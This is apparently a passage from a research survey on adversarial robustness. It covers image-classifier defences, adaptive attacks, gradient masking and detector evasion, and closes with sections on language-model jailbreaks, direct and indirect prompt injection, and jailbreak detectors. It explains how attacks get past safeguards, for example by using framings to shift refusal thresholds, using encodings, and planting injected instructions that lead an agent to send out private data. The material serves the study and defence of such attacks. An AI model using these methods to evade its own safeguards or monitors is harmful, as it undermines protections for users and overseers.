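The 2025 paper by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues assumes that attackers will discover new attacks. It sets two limits on the model's loss over all known attacks. The stricter limit normally applies, and the looser one applies during a grace period after someone discovers a new attack. The model must therefore have some robustness to a new attack from the start, and the defender must bring its loss within the stricter limit by the end of the grace period.

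Their method, continual robust training, has two stages:

1. Before deployment, train the model on the attacks known at that point, for 100 passes through the data.
2. When a new attack appears, fine-tune the existing model for 10 passes, either on the new attack alone or on a mixture of old and new ones.

Both stages include a penalty on the distance between the logits of an original image and those of its most distant altered version:

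$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{u \in C(x_i)}\|h(u)-h(x_i)\|_2 ,$$

where C is the perturbation set of the attack in use. The paper proves that the difference in loss between two attacks is limited by the sum of these distances for both attacks, plus a term for sampling error. Unlike the 2022 bound, this one doesn't require either perturbation set to contain the other.

In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 defender initially knows of an l2 attack, then learns of StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor attacks, in that order. The table shows the first update, when the defender fine-tunes on StAdv alone.

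| Stage | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 training | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| After fine-tuning on StAdv | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| l2 training with penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| After fine-tuning on StAdv with penalty | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 21.1% |

Without the penalty, the model lost 24 points of accuracy against the l2 attack it had started with. The penalty reduced this loss to about eight points. It also gave the initial model considerable robustness to StAdv before the defender knew of that attack. But even with the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv lowered accuracy under the l-infinity attack from 34.0% to 21.4%. The defender had not yet discovered the l-infinity attack, so testing only known attacks would have missed this drop.

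The best overall version with the penalty uses a fine-tuning method by Croce and Hein, which picks one known attack for each batch, favouring attacks with the highest recent loss. After all four attacks, this model had 87.6% clean accuracy, 58.9% average accuracy and 34.9% union accuracy. Without the penalty, the same fine-tuning method reached 29.4% union accuracy.

The total training time was 27 hours, compared with 61 for training from scratch with the maximum objective. Fine-tuning with the maximum objective and no penalty also took 27 hours, so the penalty did not produce the saving. Fine-tuning without the penalty also reached a slightly higher union accuracy, 36.0%, with clean accuracy of 83.6%. The penalty slowed the initial training but cut the last update from 8.5 hours to 3.4, which matters if the goal is to respond quickly.

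Training from scratch did better than fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As in the 2022 paper, the l2 and l-infinity results in the main experiment come from AutoAttack. The StAdv and ReColor results come from standard 20-step attacks, so a stronger search could lower the union accuracies.

### One model for a range of budgets

An attacker can also keep the same kind of change and vary its size. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate networks at several l-infinity budgets and tested each at all of them. At each test budget, the best network was usually the one trained at that budget. They then designed a single model, the threat conditional network (TCN), that takes the budget as an input and adjusts to it.

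The TCN consists of an ordinary network and a small added one. The small network receives ε and produces a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the main network's features F(x), which become

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\,F(x) + B(\varepsilon).$$

For each training example, the defender picks a random attack budget, attacks the example within that budget and supplies the budget to the model. The addition increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. The table compares a TCN with ordinary adversarial training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under 20-step projected gradient descent.

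| Model | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| TCN, given the true budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |

The third row assumes that the defender knows how large a change the attacker has made. In practice, the defender would have to estimate this, and Hou and Liu leave that problem to future work. If the defender sets the TCN for unaltered images and the attacker uses a change of 8/255, accuracy falls to 11.7%.

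The last row is therefore the fairest comparison with an ordinary model. The TCN still does better than the network trained at 8/255 in every column, but most of its advantage on unaltered images disappears. Hou and Liu also tested the TCN with AutoAttack and report that it matched or exceeded the separately trained networks. They do not describe an attack that exploits the budget setting, for example by misleading a system that estimates the budget from the image.

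The method was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With a larger network, the TCN had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained at that budget. The TCN also worked at budgets between those used in training, such as 5/255 and 7/255. All these budgets are within the largest one used in training, so the attacks are foreseen. The "continuum" in the paper's title is a range of sizes for one kind of change, and the image tests did not include attacks such as StAdv.

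### Purifying the input

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the attacker's perturbation before the image reaches it. DiffPure, a method from 2022, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The defender adds noise to the input to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. The diffusion model learns from clean images, so the defender does not need to choose an attack to train against.

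Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a model that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Such a model divides the image into patches and works out which visible patches are relevant to each hidden one. Small adversarial changes disturb these relationships, and the reconstruction becomes much worse. The defender uses this as follows:

1. Hide some patches of the input and reconstruct them from the rest.
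2. Compute the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the input.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that reduces the error, within a set limit.
4. Repeat, then pass the result to the classifier.

In symbols, with step size λ, each round is

$$x^{s} = \mathrm{Clip}\left(x^{s-1} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1})\right).$$

This defence uses projected gradient descent, which is usually an attack method. The strongest version fine-tunes MaskDiT, a diffusion model that fills in patches, with a classification loss.

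Such defences are hard to test because they combine random choices with many steps of computation. An attack may fail because it cannot find a useful gradient, even when some change to the input would fool the classifier. Dou and colleagues therefore used an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. It runs projected gradient descent for 200 steps through both the purifier and the classifier, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs. The table compares this attack with AutoAttack on the strongest version of the defence, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

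| Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 75.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.9% | 40.1% | 29.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.4% | 66.1% | 55.9% |

AutoAttack overestimated robustness by at least ten percentage points on every dataset. The choice of test also affects the comparison with adversarial training. Dou and colleagues compared their purifier's 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with 63.4% for an adversarially trained classifier. Under the adaptive attack, the purifier's accuracy was 62.1%, slightly below the classifier's 63.4%. The purifier still has higher clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained classifier used a million extra training images.

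DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.2% under the adaptive attack. Under an l2 attack with a budget of 1, accuracy was 60.8% for DiffPure and 73.6% for the strongest version of AMRM-Pure, so both methods offer some protection against more than one norm. These figures come from samples of 512 test images, so they are uncertain by a few percentage points.

Even the adaptive attack's results may overstate AMRM-Pure's robustness. Each purification step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the sign usually stays the same when the input changes very slightly. An attacker using exact gradients therefore treats the purifier's correction as fixed and learns nothing about how to change it. An attacker who replaced the sign with a smooth approximation might do better.

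RobustBench generally excludes purification defences. Its rules, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, bar randomness and optimisation loops because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. Purification is also slow. The strongest version of AMRM-Pure took about 30 seconds to process a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, and DiffPure took about 12 seconds.

### Whether one model can cover everything

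Hou and Liu argue that a network needs conflicting features to handle different threats. Training at a large budget makes its features smoother, which helps against strong attacks but removes detail that it needs to classify clean images. A single fixed set of features is therefore a compromise between the two. The results for StAdv suggest a similar conflict between kinds of change, since fine-tuning on it sharply reduced robustness to l2 and l-infinity attacks.

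However, some of this conflict comes from the training method. The TCN with a fixed setting did better than the 8/255 specialist at every budget, including 8/255. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues got higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding attacks to training one at a time than by training on all four from the start. These improvements show that the earlier results did not reflect a fixed limit.

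Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the hardest single attack. In the 2025 experiments, a network trained only on l-infinity attacks reached about 51% against them. If no network of this design can do better, union accuracy over the four attacks cannot exceed about 51%. The best result was 37.4%, almost 14 points lower. Training may have failed to find a better model, which would leave room for improvement, or the gap could reflect a real conflict between the attacks. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

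Specialised models avoid the compromise only if the defender knows which one to use. Hou and Liu also tested an ensemble. It had five times as many parameters as a single network, but its accuracy at 8/255 was 20.1%, less than half that of the single network trained at that budget. A system that chooses one specialised model for each input gives the attacker another component to attack.

Defenders who update a system repeatedly do not have to predict every attack. However, the system is exposed until each update is ready, and an update can weaken it against attacks that nobody has found yet. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues consider it an open question whether fine-tuning or retraining on all known attacks is better.

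People can recognise a stop sign that is snowy, warped or oddly coloured, which is some reason to think that a single system could do much better. The comparison is not quite fair, because the attacks in ImageNet-UA use the gradients of the network under test, and nobody can compute such gradients for a person.

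## Attacks designed against a particular defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack built after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attack has to take the change into account. AutoAttack instead runs the same attacks on every model, and it overstated the robustness of the purifier AMRM-Pure.

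An attack designed against a particular defence is hard to classify as known or unknown. It often runs projected gradient descent within the budget that the defender announced, so it is foreseen by Dai and colleagues' definition. But its loss function may contain parts of the defence, so nobody can write that function until the defence exists. The attack comes closest to a known unknown, because the defender can expect adaptive attacks without knowing which one will work. A certified defence avoids this uncertainty within its perturbation set.

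### What the attacker knows about a detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge:** the attacker targets the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
- **Limited knowledge:** the attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
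- **Perfect knowledge:** the attacker also has the detector's parameters, and can attack the detector and the classifier together.

A detector that fails against the first attacker will also fail against the other two, and one that withstands the third will also withstand the second, who has limited knowledge. The limited-knowledge test is therefore worth running only on a detector that passes the first test and fails the third.

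For some perfect-knowledge attacks, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an additional class, "adversarial". If Z<sub>j</sub> are the classifier's logits and D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image, the logit of the additional class is

$$G_{N+1}(x) = (D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_j(x).$$

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 5. If D is 0.2, the additional logit is 6, so the merged classifier outputs "adversarial". If D is −0.2, the additional logit is 4, so it outputs an ordinary class. An attacker who makes the merged classifier output a chosen ordinary class has therefore got past both parts.

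Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker with zero knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge got past all ten, and five provided no additional robustness. The detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. It caught 81% of stronger Carlini–Wagner attacks while wrongly flagging 28% of clean images. An attacker with perfect knowledge defeated it completely.

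Some detectors relied on incidental properties of the data. In MNIST, the pixels around the edge of a digit are nearly always zero, and ordinary attacks change them. One detector that appeared to recognise adversarial images was mostly detecting these changes, which an attacker can avoid making. Another detector flagged images whose features had a low density under the training data. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time.

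The most effective detector used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and flagged images whose predictions varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images, which made the defence look much stronger than it was. Their second attack used a loss averaged over several random versions of the network and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes about five times as large as without the defence, but they were still too small to see.

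### Gradient masking

Many defences look robust because they hide the gradient that an attack follows, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a value of 0.54 has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. But adding 0.02 gives 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5 and may change the output.

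Athalye and colleagues identified three ways in which the design of a defence can cause masking, and an attack technique for each.

| Cause | Example | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful gradient | JPEG compression | Run the step normally, but use the gradient of a similar smooth function |
| Randomness | Resizing the image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
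| A very long computation | Purifying the image in a loop | Search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged |

The first technique is easy to apply to a purifier g whose output is close to its input. The attacker treats g as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still tends to find an adversarial example.

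Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The paper for each defence claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, including that of Mądry and colleagues, and the attacks did not disprove the claims made for them.

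One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, represents each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack lowered this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had been trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it had not learned to withstand a strong one.

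Testers can look for signs of gradient masking. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples where gradient descent finds none. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, any attack should reduce accuracy to zero. If one of these checks fails, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist, as the short attacks on adversarial logit pairing did.

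Gradient masking can occur without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that ordinary classifiers trained on voting data were so confident that the limited precision of computer arithmetic rounded their gradients to exactly zero. A modified loss restored the gradients.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, designers were testing nearly all their new defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past them all, substantially lowering the accuracy claimed for each.

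Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. Some designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had used a loss that was a poor measure of success, so maximising it might not produce an adversarial example. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. In most cases, Tramèr and colleagues worked out which component of the defence mattered, wrote a loss aimed at it, and revised the loss when the attack failed.

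Tramèr and colleagues (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work, by giving them the papers and code of published defences and asking them to produce adversarial images. The best agent succeeded on 21% of the real defences, and another succeeded on 75% of simplified versions written for teaching. The agents used models from early 2025 or before. AI systems have since become much better at programming and research, so current agents could probably defeat far more than 21% of the real defences.

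### Re-evaluations from 2024 to 2026

Defences still fail in the same ways. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Attacks on it produced patterns that looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, adding one attack technique at a time.

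| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Built on a copy that takes a simple average of the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Also averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% |
| Also using more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest single drop came from replacing the rule that combined the layers, because that rule had been masking the gradient. The first version of the attackers' paper mistakenly reported results from perturbations that exceeded the budget, because each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

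A defence can also exploit a standard attack's definition of success. In a dummy-class defence, each real class has a dummy partner, and the system translates a dummy prediction back into the real class. AutoAttack tries to push any other logit above that of the correct class. For a picture of a cat, the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", which the system reads as "cat". Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, instead pushed down both logits at once, so that the attack succeeded only if

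$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i ,$$

where K is the number of real classes and y + K is the dummy partner of class y. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reduced the accuracy of a leading defence from 58.6% to 29.5%.

Three other papers from 2026 report smaller tests:

- *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) attacked an older defence, AAA-sine, which distorts the scores a model returns in order to mislead attackers who search by sending queries. The attacker lowers the reported loss until it stops improving, then tries raising it, and keeps alternating. Accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.
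- *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image transformations for AI agents that read web pages. When the attacker learned that the agent used JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. There were only 60 pages, so both figures are uncertain by several points or more.
- *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tested its own defence for CLIP on ImageNet. An attack that also tried to keep the defence's detector quiet lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. When the attack gave ten times as much weight to the detector, accuracy rose to 34.7%.

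The last result shows that an adaptive test can easily be too weak. Putting more weight on evading the detector makes the attack less effective at fooling the classifier, so testing only the larger weight would have overstated robustness by seven points.

Purifiers based on diffusion models have had a similar history. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that they appeared robust because testers computed inaccurate gradients and tried only one random purification of each image. A real attacker may be able to submit an image repeatedly, and an image that gets through 30% of the time has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. *TARO* (2026) reports that a DiffBreak attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although newer ones held up substantially better. That attack limits how different the image looks instead of its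 l-infinity distance from the original, so the 0% does not refute a claim about l-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

Some defences remain largely effective under adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested purifiers that compress and reconstruct an image. Those that produced realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy under several adaptive attacks. Attacks that used true gradients were usually the strongest against them, as expected when a defence does not mask its gradients. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better, which is one of the warning signs of masking.

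### From a detector to a classifier

Detecting an adversarial image seems easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Call a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of x within ε. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier does the following:

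1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the detector's label for that image, or guess if there is none.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector labels x̂ in step 1, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but

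$$d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \leq \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon ,$$

so x′ is also within the distance at which the detector gives no wrong labels. Error-correcting codes work in the same way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A claim about detection therefore implies a claim about classification, which researchers can compare with existing classification results, which have been tested much more thoroughly. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist. The best classifier known in 2021 reached about 79%.

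Tramèr checked fourteen published detectors, and twelve implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr added them up. For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues wrongly flagged up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks, and its classifier misclassified 5% of clean images. These errors total at most 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%.

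| CIFAR-10 detector | Budget | Claimed accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2019 | l2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues, 2021 | l2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | l-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of the fourteen papers had tested only fixed attacks, which is the most likely explanation for such high figures. Modest claims can also be wrong. For example, the detector by Roth and colleagues passes this check, but it was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues had already broken.

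#### Limits of the argument

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use because step 2 searches a vast number of images, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted one when the detector is a neural network. A surprising detection claim could therefore be true if unlimited computing time made robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this, because adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that they are limited more by data than by computing power. Since the construction needs no additional training data, this is a reason to suspect such detection claims, but it doesn't prove any particular one false.

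The argument is even weaker for certified defences, because anyone with unlimited time could certify a classifier by checking every image in the perturbation set. The published results nevertheless fit the factor of two closely. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the inequality above, which sticker size, measured as a number of adjoining pixels, does not obey.

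Tramèr's argument has a further gap for detectors that rely on a secret. Kaul and colleagues' detector, for example, uses a secret rounding pattern, and they prove guarantees for it under stated assumptions. Tramèr's argument applies if no image within the budget evades the detector. If some images do evade it and the secret only makes them hard to find, the search in step 2 may come across one and return a wrong label. A strong detector of this kind would not imply a strong classifier, but it would stay strong only while the secret was kept.

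### Attackers who do not compute gradients

Critics of worst-case testing reply that it overstates the danger because real attackers use much cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, wrote, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify an attacker who computed gradients in practice.

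Their evidence includes 4,600 samples about which a phishing detector was uncertain. About 100 of these, or roughly 2%, were adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which requires no knowledge of the model's parameters. They have little reason to do anything more elaborate while this works. A company deciding what to fix first may learn more from those 100 examples than from running projected gradient descent again.

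However, the sample can't show how common sophisticated attacks are. It contained only cases where the detector was uncertain, and a successful gradient-based attack might make the detector confident that a page is harmless. Attackers may also change their methods once the crude ones stop working, as spammers did when filters began to extract text from images. If AI agents can write adaptive attacks, sophisticated attacks will become easier to carry out.

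The phishing case also shows a weakness in the usual worst-case tests, which assume a stronger search than these attackers used but allow a narrower set of changes. Cropping or masking part of an image can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a model with high robust accuracy within that limit may still fail.

A phishing page that gets past the detector must still deceive a person, so Yuan, Hao and colleagues study how users perceive such pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* A more realistic perturbation set could contain only the crops, masks and blurs that leave a page convincing. A tester could then search that set for the most damaging change, as ImageNet-UA does with snowflakes.

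## The same distinctions in language models

Like the makers of phishing pages, people who attack language models can change an input a great deal and still get what they want. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts an attack as successful if the attacker submits P′, a modified version of a request P, and the model responds with an on-topic answer to P.

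In a prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions that compete with those the model is supposed to follow. A user may do this directly, to override the instructions of the company that built the application. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

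Injected text doesn't have to contain a jailbreak. Forwarding an email is a harmless task that a model should do when the owner of the inbox asks, but the same instruction is an attack if it comes from a stranger's email.

### Why text has no agreed perturbation set

For images, researchers can use distance as a stand-in for change in meaning, as long as the perturbation budget is small. Text has no comparable distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence can change every word and keep the meaning.

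A defender can still define a narrow set, such as every suffix of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) that could be added to a request. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> such suffixes, but the set excludes every rewording of the request itself.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, describe a prompt as a combination of a goal and a framing. Many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and change only the framing. In their simplified account, carrying out a task has rewards r and penalties b, and the framing F determines how much weight ω each consideration gets. The model complies if

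$$\omega(F)\cdot(r-b) > U ,$$

where U is a threshold learned in training. Suppose a task scores 3 for usefulness and −5 for harm, and U is 0. With equal weights of 0.5 the total is −1, and the model refuses. A framing that shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the total to 1.4, and the model complies. The formula is an assumption borrowed from research on human attitudes, but it shows how an attacker could succeed without changing the goal.

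The natural perturbation set would then be every framing of the same goal. Nobody can list these framings, and the set depends on the model. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow requests written in a standard text encoding that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not read. As models become able to process more kinds of input, attackers get more ways to express a request.

Without an agreed set of perturbations, a defender cannot certify robustness in general. Dai and colleagues' definition of an unforeseen attack is also hard to apply, because it compares two perturbation sets.

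### One output, one request or many

Attackers of language models may have any of three goals.

| Goal | Outputs that count as success | Requests the attack must work on |
|---|---|---|
| Force one exact output | One string of text | Usually one |
| Get a harmful answer to a given request | Any answer that serves the request | One |
| Find a universal jailbreak | Any answer that serves each request | Most or all requests in some domain |

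Attacks that force an exact output have the highest error specificity, which is how precisely the attacker chooses the output. These attacks matter most for agents, models that can take actions. An attacker who wants an agent to send private data to a particular address gains nothing if the agent gets one character of the address wrong.

An attacker who wants a harmful answer to a given request has a goal between those of a targeted and an untargeted attack, like making a classifier label a husky as anything except a dog. Many outputs would satisfy the attacker, but nonsense would not, although it is also a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues therefore used three labels: the model refused, it gave an on-topic answer, or the result was unclear. The attack specificity (choice of inputs) is high because the request is fixed.

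Some attacks aim for an exact output only as a means to another. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that search for text that makes the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, in the hope that a harmful answer follows. The model may begin that way and then refuse, or it may comply without using the phrase. How often an attack produces the phrase is therefore a poor measure of how often it produces a harmful answer.

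A universal jailbreak has low attack specificity, since one method has to work on many requests. Let s(a, r) be 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request r, and 0 otherwise. Over m requests,

$$\max_a \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r} s(a,r) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}\max_a s(a,r).$$

The left side is the success rate of the best single jailbreak, and the right side is the success rate of an attacker who may choose a different jailbreak for each request. Wei and colleagues measured both on 32 harmful requests. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of them against GPT-4 and 84% against Claude v1.3. For both models, each request had at least one attack, out of 28, that worked. A defence can therefore block every jailbreak that would work on all requests and still fail on each request against some other jailbreak.

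A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreak techniques on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without them, but 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Counting only refusals would make the two techniques look equally harmful.

### Mismatched generalisation

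Developers first pretrain a language model on a very wide range of text. They then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and less varied set of examples. Wei and colleagues proposed that some jailbreaks work because of mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Such an input is out-of-distribution for safety training but within the range of pretraining, so the model can interpret the request and does not refuse it.

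Wei and colleagues' encoding experiment supports this explanation, because the weakness appeared only in models capable enough to understand the encoded input. GPT-4 answered 3% of harmful requests in plain text, and Claude v1.3 answered none. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests, and Claude answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and its replies to 91% were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

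Wei and colleagues described a second cause of some jailbreaks, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Such a prompt can be in plain English and resemble the examples used in safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this work by relating attacks to the kinds of language covered in each stage of training. It also notes that researchers still do not fully understand why safeguards fail against particular attacks.

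The comparison with out-of-distribution images fails when nobody can state the training distribution. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a very large model may need 11 trillion tokens of training text, which developers collect from many sources. Outsiders usually cannot inspect that text or the examples used in safety training, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Even a developer who can search all the data will find that almost no long prompt appears in it word for word. The explanation would be circular if the only evidence that safety training did not cover an input were that the model failed to refuse it.

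Low density is not a reliable sign of a jailbreak either. A perplexity filter is a density-based detector that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one against seven jailbreak attacks, and it did not change the success rate of any of them. A stricter threshold might have caught some attacks, but it would also have rejected more legitimate prompts written in code or a rare language.

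The problem is clearest in indirect prompt injection, where an instruction to forward an email looks the same whether the user or an attacker wrote it. As with the vandal's stickers on the stop sign, the system cannot tell the purpose from the input alone, so it has to track where each piece of text came from.

### Tests on held-out jailbreaks

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained BERT, a small language model, to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. When the training data included every type of jailbreak, the classifier caught 98.3% of the jailbreaks in the test set. They then withheld one type at a time from the training data.

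| Type withheld from training | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a character | 96% |
| Asking it to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming special access | 100% |
| Asking it to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Making an ethical argument for an answer | 92% |

The three types in the middle rows all belong to one group, which the paper calls privilege escalation, so withholding one left two similar types in the training data. The ethical arguments were the least like the other types, and the classifier missed them most often. Some examples of a withheld type probably also remained in the training data, because Hawkins and colleagues assigned many of the type labels with another classifier, which was just over 80% accurate.

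Pu and colleagues tried to teach models what jailbreaks have in common. They analysed 13 jailbreak techniques and identified 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating text. They then trained models to look for these manipulations and work out the underlying request in a prompt. In a second stage of training, they rewarded the models for proposing manipulations not on the list.

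They tested the method on three attacks that the list largely covers and four newer ones that it does not. The table gives the attacks' average success rates on 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. For the other defences, "covered" and "not covered" only separate older attacks from newer ones.

| Defence | Three covered attacks | Four attacks not covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 91.7% |
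| Perplexity filter | 67.5% | 91.7% |
| R2D, which trains the model to reason about safety | 7.0% | 29.1% |
| SafeDecoding, which adjusts how the model picks words | 4.3% | 9.8% |
| Training on manipulations | 0.7% | 4.2% |

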